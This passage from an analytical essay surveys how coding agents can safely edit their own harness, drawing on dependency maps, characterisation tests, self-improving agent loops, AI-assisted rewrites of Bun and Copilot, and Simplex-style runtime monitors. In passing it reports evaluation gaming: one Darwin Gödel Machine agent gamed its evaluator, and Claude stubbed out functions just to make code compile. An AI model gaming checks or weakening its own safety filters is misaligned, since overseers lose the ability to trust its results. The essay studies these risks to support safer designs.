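Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Each task comes with pass-to-pass tests and tests that a correct fix should make pass. They gave the first 100 tasks to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model run in compressed form on consumer hardware. One set-up used an ordinary prompt, another added instructions to write tests before the fix, and another added the map and its short instructions.

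| | No aid | Test-first instructions | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Empty patches | 14% | 25% | 26% |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one such test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke all of them | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The share of tests broken fell by 70%, but most of that drop comes from two tasks. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the agent broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests without the map and 12 with it. In another, it broke all 80 without the map and submitted nothing with it. There were 407 fewer failures with the map, and these two tasks account for 390 of them. The poor result for test-first instructions also comes mostly from a few tasks. Four tasks produced 683 of the 799 failures, and in two of them the unaided agent had submitted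 nothing that could break a test.

The share of patches with at least one regression did not fall. It was 26 of 86 without aid and 25 of 74 with the map. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests because a patch that breaks 322 tests is much worse than one that breaks a single test. That is a fair way to measure severity, although one mistake in a widely imported file can make hundreds of tests fail together. The map seems to have made patches that break many tests rarer, but an admission gate that rejects an edit after any failure is affected only by the number of patches with regressions, and the map made almost no difference to that.

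Alonso and colleagues attribute the extra empty patches to caution, saying the agent held back when the map showed a high risk. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the test-first instructions led to nearly as many empty patches without any map. The tool's instructions were also shorter than the test-first ones, which could have helped a small model. To test this, they shortened the prompt without adding a map, and the share of tasks solved fell from 30% to 20%. Brevity is therefore unlikely to explain the tool's benefits, but they measured solved tasks in this test, not regressions.

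In every set-up, all the patches that broke a pass-to-pass test had also failed to solve their task. If the same held for self-modification, checking whether an edit achieved its aim would be enough to reject most harmful edits. But this result comes from one small model fixing bugs, and the harmful trim_history() edit did achieve its aim of saving tokens.

A second trial used 25 tasks, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and a different agent. With the map, the agent solved 8 tasks instead of 6 and submitted 17 patches instead of 10. Neither version caused any regressions, so this trial couldn't confirm that the map reduces them. It does suggest that a map can help a weak agent find its way around a project.

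### TDAD's self-improvement loop

Between the two trials, Alonso and colleagues had Claude Code improve TDAD itself in a loop. In each round, the agent read the history of earlier attempts and made one change to the tool's files. If the unit tests (tests of small parts of the program) failed, the loop undid the change. Otherwise it ran the benchmark and undid the change only if the share of tasks solved fell. After five rejections in a row, the loop restored the best version so far. To stop the agent from tampering with its evaluation, they made the evaluation script read-only and checked it against a stored checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

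The loop accepted 4 of 15 changes. The first, which cut the instructions from 107 lines to 20, had by far the largest effect, and the agent then solved 50% of the tasks. The other three improved the way TDAD matches tests to code. The agent solved fewer tasks with changes that expanded the code parser or made the instructions more prescriptive, and the loop discarded them.

Alonso and colleagues report that the share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 60% with no regressions. But the loop had only ten tasks, which can't produce a share of 12%, so the starting figure must come from a different set and the true gain is uncertain. The comparison on 25 other tasks is a better guide, with 32% solved using the improved tool and 24% solved without any tool.

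This was not quite self-modification, since Claude Code was editing a dependency-mapping tool for another agent. The tool's developers improved it by trial and error, in a loop that relied on unit tests, a benchmark and rollback and had no step for consulting a dependency map.

### Dependencies that a static map misses

Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that TDAD's static analysis cannot capture dynamic dispatch or code that a program replaces or generates while running. Each could hide code that uses trim_history(). The planner might call a method named shorten() on an object whose type depends on the user's settings. A plugin might swap in its own version of trim_history() when the agent starts, and the map would still show an arrow to the original. Or the harness might assemble a function from a text template, so a call to trim_history() exists only while the program runs.

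The safety filter takes the function's name from a configuration file, so TDAD, which parses only Python files, would miss the link. A plain text search of the whole project would find the name, but the agent would still have to work out which component reads that setting. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, give a similar example in which changing one timeout in a configuration file affects a database connection pool, a load balancer and a third component, all in different modules. Lin and colleagues added such links to one version of their map, but found diminishing returns and recommend the denser map only for projects with many implicit dependencies.

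*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a real bug in a wireless card's driver, which froze the card when a Linux computer went to sleep. The driver doesn't load its firmware through a direct call, so an agent with a call graph followed the graph into the wrong files and never reached the right one. An agent with ordinary text search ranked the right file first. In another bug, a network file transfer froze the kernel, and the fault lay two layers below the symptom. This time the agent with the call graph found the right file, and the one with text search missed it.

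Dependency maps can miss most of the code that a change affects. Stengg and colleagues examined 263 bug-fixing commits (saved sets of changes) from Java projects. They separated the changes that fixed the bug from those that became necessary as a consequence, and tested whether static analysis could predict the latter. The analysis found 23.5% of the affected pieces of code by following direct dependencies, and only 15.8% of the pieces it flagged were affected. When three language-model agents refined the list, the figures rose to 33.8% and 32.9%.

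These figures somewhat understate how well maps work. The analysis followed only direct links, and the affected code included methods that didn't exist yet, which no map could contain. Stengg and colleagues also counted only code that the developers had to change, whereas someone worried about regressions wants to find everything that could break. People find the task hard too. When three experienced evaluators labelled the same 100 commits, their lists of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average.

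Maps also go out of date as soon as an agent starts editing. In *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, Shi (2026) renamed a function, updated its caller and immediately queried several mapping tools. One was CodeGraph, which can list a function's callers and dependents and the test files that cover a source file (*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, 2026). In all 30 trials, CodeGraph at some point combined the new source code with a call to the old function name, although no version of the program had ever contained both. Another tool did the same in all 30 of its trials until someone refreshed it by hand. An agent could take such an answer as evidence of a broken call and change code that was already correct. Shi's own tool avoids this by answering from one complete version of the code or making the agent wait.

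For an agent's harness, the most serious omission from a call graph may be the base model. The text that trim_history() returns goes into the model's input and influences what the model does next, but no function call connects the two, so the graph has no arrow between them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent's harness. Some releases, including ones that changed how the harness manages context, passed their functional tests but made the agent less effective or less efficient. A perfect map of the code could at most have shown the developers that the changed code feeds the model, not that the agent would get worse.

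### Maps and stronger models

Alonso and colleagues left trials with frontier models to future work. Other 2026 experiments tested dependency maps with more capable agents, but they mostly measured whether the agent found the right code and solved the task, not how many regressions it caused.

A good agent may need a map less. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug-fixing tasks, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex, using plain text search, located all the functions to change in 83.2% of tasks. LocAgent, an agent built around a code graph, did so in 59.5% under matched conditions. They then added information about calls and inheritance to the source files as comments. This raised Codex's success at locating functions by 2.2 percentage points and roughly halved the variation between repeated runs, but used about 10% more input tokens. When they instead offered the call graph as an optional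 tool in a pilot on 20 tasks, the agent seldom used it.

Sepidband and colleagues tested Claude Code, running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, with five kinds of map. All five helped it find faults in the Linux kernel: the right file was among its top ten guesses in 76–83% of cases, compared with 72% without a map, and it used 25–39% fewer tokens. But on program repair tasks, it solved between 44.3% and 50.6% with a map and 49.0% without. A task counted as solved only if every pass-to-pass test still passed, so a large reduction in regressions should have raised the share of tasks solved. In most of the cases where an agent with a map failed and the unaided agent succeeded, the agent with the map had found the right files but written the wrong fix.

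Recent agents still cause regressions. *WideSWE* (2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on changes that spanned several code repositories. The best, a GPT model with Codex, left 1.2% of the pass-to-pass tests failing, and the worst left 7.3%. TDAD's small model broke 6.08% without a map, on different and probably easier tasks. Over series of 20 requests, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found at least one regression in 22.9% of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and 35.1% of those by GPT-6 Astra. So strong agents still have something to gain from knowing what depends on their edits. No one has tested whether a map would prevent these regressions, and the repair results give little reason to expect a large effect.

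### Naur's objection and the case for a partial map

Peter Naur would have doubted that any dependency map could be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up in their heads. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur saw the program text and its documentation as secondary products that can't convey the whole theory.

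His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and many written discussions of the design. But in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, which the documentation discussed at length. The first group noticed at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made that structure useless.

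According to Naur, someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the real-world activity it supports, say why each part is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought the last ability could not be reduced to rules. In his view, when the team that has the theory breaks up, the program "dies", even if it still runs, and rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He would rather have a new team discard the program text and start again.

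A dependency map is also a document in this sense. A complete one would contain an arrow from the safety filter to trim_history(), but it would not show that the filter relies on the agent's rules being in the first message. An agent is also in a worse position than Naur's second group because, unless its harness has stored useful notes, it starts every task as a newcomer with only the text.

But Naur's evidence is a few cases he knew from experience, all involving human teams, and his claim that revival is impossible goes well beyond them. He was also concerned mainly with gradual decay. He accepted that there are usually many ways to make a given change that all produce correct outward behaviour, though some fit the theory and others are mere patches. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about years of careless edits than as a reason to think any single edit is unsafe.

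Defenders of mapping can also reply that safe editing requires much less than a full theory. UT Austin's lecture slides *Changing code you do not fully understand* maintain that an editor doesn't need to have the whole repository in mind, but does need to know what must stay true of the part that will change (its invariants), which code is responsible for it (its owners) and what uses it (its consumers). The slides work through a build system that failed to update lecture documents when shared files changed. A search found 12 scripts that used the same shared code. Fixing only the reported document would have left 11 others out of date, so the right repair declared the dependency for the whole group. The slides then recommend checking that a change to a shared file triggers a rebuild and that a change to an unrelated file does not, before building everything.

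Partial maps also seem feasible. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a method for ranking the code most likely to be affected by a change. In 81.48% of cases, at least one of the top ten results was actually affected. One correct result may be enough to make an agent look further, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that the files an agent visits during a task tend to form a connected region of the dependency graph, so the graph is a reasonable guide to where to look. However, only 46.2% of the things the agents touched appeared in the graph.

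A sufficient partial map for trim_history() would list only two consumers, the planner and the safety filter, and one invariant, that trimming must keep the first message. Search tools can find the consumers, but someone has to read the filter's code to discover the invariant.

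## The case for testing changes without fully understanding them

Whoever edits trim_history() can discover that it must keep the first message by reading the safety filter's code, or by running the harness on a long conversation before and after the edit and checking whether the filter still blocks a forbidden deletion. Advocates of testing think such a test is usually enough. They argue that nobody fully understands a large program, so requiring full understanding would forbid almost every change, including the ones that human programmers make safely every day. If tests cover the behaviour that matters, whoever edits the code only has to preserve that behaviour.

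The argument is stronger for a harness than for most software, because the effect of an edit depends on how the base model responds to it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. Any coding agent would seem to benefit from one, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A trial might show whether the tool helps in a particular setup when reading its code would not.

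### Characterisation tests

*Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), by the programmer Michael Feathers, describes how to change poorly understood code. Feathers defines legacy code as code without tests. In his method, a programmer first finds the places that need to change and the places where a test could observe the effects. The programmer then removes whatever prevents the code from running in a test, and writes characterisation tests that record the code's current behaviour before editing it.

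Writing such a test takes little thought. The programmer calls the code with some input and asserts a result that is certainly wrong. The test fails, the failure message shows the real result, and the programmer copies that result into the test.

For trim_history(), the agent could begin by asserting that the function returns nothing for a 50-message conversation. The test would fail and show that the function returned message 1 and messages 12 to 50. After the edit, the same call returns messages 31 to 50. The edit was meant to remove messages 12 to 30, but it also removed message 1. An agent that noticed this might ask why the old version treated the first message differently. But an agent told to save tokens might count the loss as a further saving and update the test to match.

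A test of the whole harness would be harder to misread. The main obstacle is that the base model's replies vary from run to run. Feathers uses "seam" for a place where a programmer can change a program's behaviour without editing the code there, and the call to the model is a natural seam. The test replaces the model with a script that returns stored replies, and late in a 50-message conversation one of these is a request to delete a customer's file. The filter blocks the deletion with the old trim_history() but not with the new one. That failure would be hard to mistake for a saving, and the tester need not know that the filter uses trim_history(). But the tester must think to try a long conversation, and test suites often omit the case that would reveal a fault.

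### STOP and SICA

Characterisation tests protect what a program already does. Self-improving agents mostly use tests to measure whether a new version does better.

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), starts with a short program that prompts a language model to improve other programs. It then runs this improver on the improver's own code and scores each new version by the quality of the programs it produces. In SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, the same agent solves coding problems and edits its own codebase, so getting better at coding should also make it better at editing itself. Zhang and colleagues describe SICA as building each new version from the best one so far, and argue that such a search can get stuck when reaching a better agent requires going through a worse one first.

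### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine scores each agent on a coding benchmark and keeps an archive of agents instead of a single best version. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run shell commands, and it had an editing tool that could only show or overwrite whole files. The base model stayed the same throughout.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share α of its benchmark tasks, and n of its children can still edit code, its weight is

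w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks (0.047). Weak agents therefore keep a small chance of becoming parents.

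OpenAI's o1 model then diagnoses the parent. It receives the agent's code, a summary of how that code is organised, the log of a task the agent failed, the failed patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. The prompt also includes advice from the developers, such as a warning against loops that might never end. The model proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request, and the parent implements it in its own codebase to produce a child agent. The system therefore examines the program before changing it, but has no step for working out what else an edit could break.

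To save money, the system evaluates each child in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, every child first attempts 10 tasks. Those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately let the archive admit any child that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent they found on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a stricter rule would have ended that line. In a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can do little damage, a bad version costs only the money spent on testing it. A company could not give its customers such versions, so it could use this kind of archive to search for good edits but would need a stricter test before release.

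### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. The SWE-bench score was not checked on a larger set in this way, and it comes from at most 200 tasks, all from three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

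The system's useful inventions were fairly ordinary. It learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace text without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The resulting agent was about as good as OpenHands, a human-designed agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same base model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

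| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The row with no archive is the most worrying for anyone who wants an agent to edit itself in place. That version kept its latest working agent whether or not that agent had improved, and it made almost no progress. A harness that accepts any edit that passes a basic check would have the same problem.

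In the second row, the original agent made every edit, and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So most of the gain came from repeatedly trying edits and keeping the good ones, and less came from agents becoming better editors. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of it, so the differences of about ten points on SWE-bench are less certain.

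Some of the improvements worked with other base models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred less well. With the two Claude models, it beat the first agent by little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result suggests that some edits mainly compensate for one model's weaknesses.

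The experiment provides mixed evidence about safety. Only 51.3% of the agents created on SWE-bench kept the basic ability to edit code. The tests caught these failures, and because of the archive, none of them mattered. But the benchmark measures how well an agent repairs other people's programs, so an agent's score might not have changed if it had dropped its rule about deleting files. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could amplify faults that the benchmark doesn't measure, and one of their agents gamed its evaluator in a separate experiment. They consider good benchmark scores necessary but not sufficient evidence of progress.

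### Hyperagents and the editing procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own diagnosis step. It also relied on the assumption that the skill measured by its benchmarks is the skill an agent needs to edit itself. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent receives the number of rounds left and the locations of the code and earlier results, but no fixed prompt specifying what to improve. It may change anything in the codebase.

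The base model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments, though a preliminary experiment let the system edit it. The hyperagent could therefore change how it looked for improvements but not how they were scored.

On Polyglot the extra freedom brought no advantage. The median result of five runs was 34.0% on the 50 search tasks and 26.7% on the full benchmark, slightly below the original system's scores. The differences appeared when agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and when they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot experiment, the search used walking forwards as its task, and the final test required a reward that would raise the robot's torso as high as possible.

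| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. Hyperagents also scored higher than the hand-adapted system in both fields, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the system found for itself roughly what a person would otherwise have had to add.

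Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better editing carries over to a new field. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The starting meta agent had a median gain of zero. Those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did little better, while those from the hyperagent runs produced large gains. The hyperagents' changes to themselves included adding a memory that lasted between rounds and a way to track performance. A fault in an evolved editing procedure would presumably carry over to new fields as well.

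### Successors and their limits

Developers have since varied almost every part of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as Ren and colleagues describe it, chooses which agent to build on based on each agent's whole line of descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) tests how far the approach can go with a single fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. The model plays text-based games and rewrites both the harness it plays with and the strategy for rewriting that harness. It does not control an outermost layer of code, the scores, or the division into training and test tasks. Zhou switched the model's reasoning off during play and on during rewriting to separate the effect of the harness from that of extra reasoning.

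Progress scores rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, 33.0 on Crafter, 25.0 on TextWorld and 15.0 on MiniHack, but did not improve on NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou's explanation is that a new harness cannot supply an ability the model lacks, and that a system that nearly always fails gets too little feedback to tell good edits from bad ones. This limits the case for testing in general, because tests can guide edits only when some versions pass and others fail.

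The four gains were measured on tasks that the system also used during its search. For parts of another game, BabaIsAI, Zhou held back 20% of the tasks, and the best evolved harnesses scored 0.98 and 1.00 on the held-back tasks. However, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* (2026), which Zhou cites, found that automatically evolved harnesses can overfit badly and may do no better than spending more computation on each task.

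### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The largest practical trials of the testing approach came in 2026, when engineers used agents to rewrite software that the agents run on. One example is Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025 and which executes JavaScript and TypeScript code. Claude Code and a good deal of other production software run on Bun, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

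Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he was tired of fixing memory errors one at a time. In Zig, programmers must themselves ensure that the program frees each piece of memory exactly once. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, except in sections marked "unsafe". Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. Agents did it in 11 days in May, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

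Bun's existing test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Willison (2026) classifies the project under conformance suites, which are tests that developers can run against different implementations of the same thing.

Sumner combined the tests with planning and review. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then made a kind of dependency map for one narrow purpose, tracing how the program used every field in its data structures to establish how long each piece of memory had to last. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each change, two other agents saw only the new code and had to find reasons why it was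 wrong.

The process also showed why the choice of test matters. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which a check that required only successful compilation would have accepted. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and later the test suite required the functions to work. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner merged the new version after he had checked that the tests were really running and every test had passed on all six platforms.

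By early July, eight weeks later, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction that updated the development server sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. Debug builds worked, but some pages stopped reloading properly in the released version. Another came from a temporary value that nobody had replaced. It lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A third made the package oxfmt appear as "oxfmtr".

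Nineteen known regressions is very few for a change of about a million lines, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs. The tests were only partly responsible for those fixes, since Bun's developers had already been running the suite on every commit while the bugs were there. The main difference was that Rust enforces rules that programmers previously had to remember. About 4% of the new code is still in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers must follow some of those rules themselves.

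Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

Agents working through Claude Code had therefore rewritten the runtime that later versions of Claude Code depend on. The runtime is one layer below the harness, so this was not quite self-modification in the sense used here. Sumner also chose the goal, adjusted the process when it went wrong, read much of the code and decided when to merge. He had some understanding of the code, because he had written the first version of Bun himself and had asked for a nearly literal translation so that his team would still recognise it.

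### The rewrite of Copilot's runtime

GitHub's project fits the definition better because it rewrote the agent's own harness. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how the company moved the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust with Copilot's help. The work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

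*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), says a single developer did most of the work while the rest of the team kept adding features. He estimates that the migration would have taken a whole team a year or two before agents.

Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual rewrite would create too much temporary code. GitHub instead replaced the runtime piece by piece through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. An interface between the two languages let the new Rust parts work alongside the remaining TypeScript. Gradual replacement makes faults easier to trace because fewer things change at a time, although each step still added an average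 of about 6,000 lines of Rust. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also moved the runtime of its Copilot Cowork agent from Python to Rust while the service was live.

Translations suit testing unusually well because the old program gives the right answer for almost every input. An edit meant to change behaviour has no such complete reference. Even for a translation, someone has to know which behaviour users rely on. When Downie moved his own blogging software to a new framework, old web addresses still had to work and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords.

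## The case for checking changes in operation

Bun's test suite missed 19 regressions that were found only after the merge. People who favor checking changes in operation consider such misses normal, because real users bring long conversations, odd filenames and requests that nobody foresaw when writing the tests or the specification. They think a system should run each change under observation, keep it if it does well, and otherwise return to the old version.

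A change can be judged by its results in operation without anyone understanding it, but the damage a bad change can do has to be limited while those results come in.

### Monitors, shadow runs and gradual release

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a stated condition while the system runs. If the condition fails, the monitor may raise an alert, block an action or restore the old version. In the trim_history() example, a monitor could check that the first message reaching the safety filter is the agent's rules. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a layer of such checks for robots, placed between what the agent intends and what the machine does. The layer checks each proposed action against a policy, watches the action as it happens, interrupts it if something looks abnormal, and can then start a rollback or let a person take over.

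In a shadow run, the new version receives real inputs but only the old version acts. Anthropic similarly advises starting its approval tool in observe-only mode. For trim_history(), the harness would shorten each live conversation with both the old and new versions and run the filter on both results. When the model tried to delete a file late in a long conversation, the filter would block the deletion using the old version's result but allow it using the new version's. Developers would see the disagreement without the customer losing any files.

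Shadow runs work better for a filter than for a whole agent. An agent's next input depends on its last action, so if the new version would have run a different command, nobody knows what that command would have returned. The comparison becomes much less informative after the two versions first differ.

Gradual release lets the new version act for only a few users at first. This shows the full consequences of a change, including how people react to it, but it exposes those users to the change's faults. It is also slow to reveal rare faults. Suppose that a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, as unauthorised deletions easily could, and that the new version handles 1,000 conversations a day. The chance of seeing the fault on the first day is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, developers would need about 30,000 conversations, which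 would take a month.

A gradual release also creates a risk of its own, because old and new versions run side by side. In *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do about It?*, Dumitraş and Narasimhan used three independent sources of data on upgrades to large business systems and found that mistakes in the upgrade procedure, such as broken dependencies, were the leading cause of failure. Rolling upgrades are vulnerable to these mistakes because they replace a system's machines a few at a time. An agent would have the same trouble if its new version saved notes in a format that the old version couldn't read.

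When something fails, developers need to know which version was responsible. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that develops new capabilities while working on the task that requires them. All its operations pass through a common interface that records which component ran, so each evaluation result can be traced to the version that produced it.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the several hundred lines of code controlling the process had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production.

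The usual safeguard was to run copies of the same software on several computers and follow the majority, but this made upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes them, even if the upgrade is good. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore wanted redundant components that could behave differently as long as each met the same requirements. For instance, an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin work differently, but both keep an airline passenger alive.

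The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs well but has not been verified, while engineers trust the simple one. A decision module lets the complex controller run only as long as the simple one could take over safely, and switches while a safe takeover is still possible. Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

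Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates runtime checking with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and also have a fast sorting program that they can't verify. They let the fast program work on the list through an interface that allows it to rearrange items but not add, remove or alter any. When the program finishes, a short check passes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails, or if the program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if nobody knows how the fast program works.

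Most control problems have no such check, since nobody can say whether a particular steering command is right. But engineers can often tell whether the simple controller could recover from the state a command would lead to. The decision module rejects commands that fail this test and accepts the rest. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. In his view, the plane should always fly within the limits the secondary controller can handle.

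Simplex was designed for upgrades. A new component first goes through a shadow run, in which it receives live data while its output is "monitored but not used". Once the output has settled, the system switches to the new component. If several components have to change together and any of the switches fails, the system can automatically return to the old ones. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and introduce any bugs they liked, and report that the control could improve but not get worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

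### What Simplex requires

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the two sets of states on which the guarantee rests. A state is admissible if the physical system is safe in it. An admissible state is recoverable if the simple controller, taking over there, would keep every later state admissible. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car three metres from a wall and driving towards it at three metres per second. The car is safe now but will hit the wall in a second, so a monitor that responds only to a violation would respond too late.

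Crenshaw calls Simplex "useless" for problems that engineers cannot divide into a minimal set of features, which the simple controller provides, and desirable extras. The system must also be able to detect whether it is safe. The pendulum prototype had to detect whether the pendulum was within its stable range, so a faulty sensor would have made it fail. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must be unable to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must run in time.

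Later work loosened one of these demands. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one way to do this, by computing where the fallback controller would take the system and keeping the latest safe trajectory ready. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to the perception systems of autonomous machines. All of these designs still need a definition of what counts as unsafe.

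A fallback for an agent's harness is easy to find, because the previous version can serve, although that version usually has a good record rather than a proof. The safe region is much harder to define. Engineers can use a pendulum's mass and the friction of its track to calculate the angles from which it can be recovered, but nobody has a comparable description for an agent with access to a command line and a customer's data. Some actions also cannot be undone, so a Simplex design would have to block an unauthorised deletion before it happened.

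The safety filter in the example was supposed to do that. It failed because it took its rules from trim_history(), a function the agent could rewrite. By Sha's standard, the design was unsound even before the edit, because a fault in the unverified part could corrupt the trusted part.

### The Self-Healing Harness

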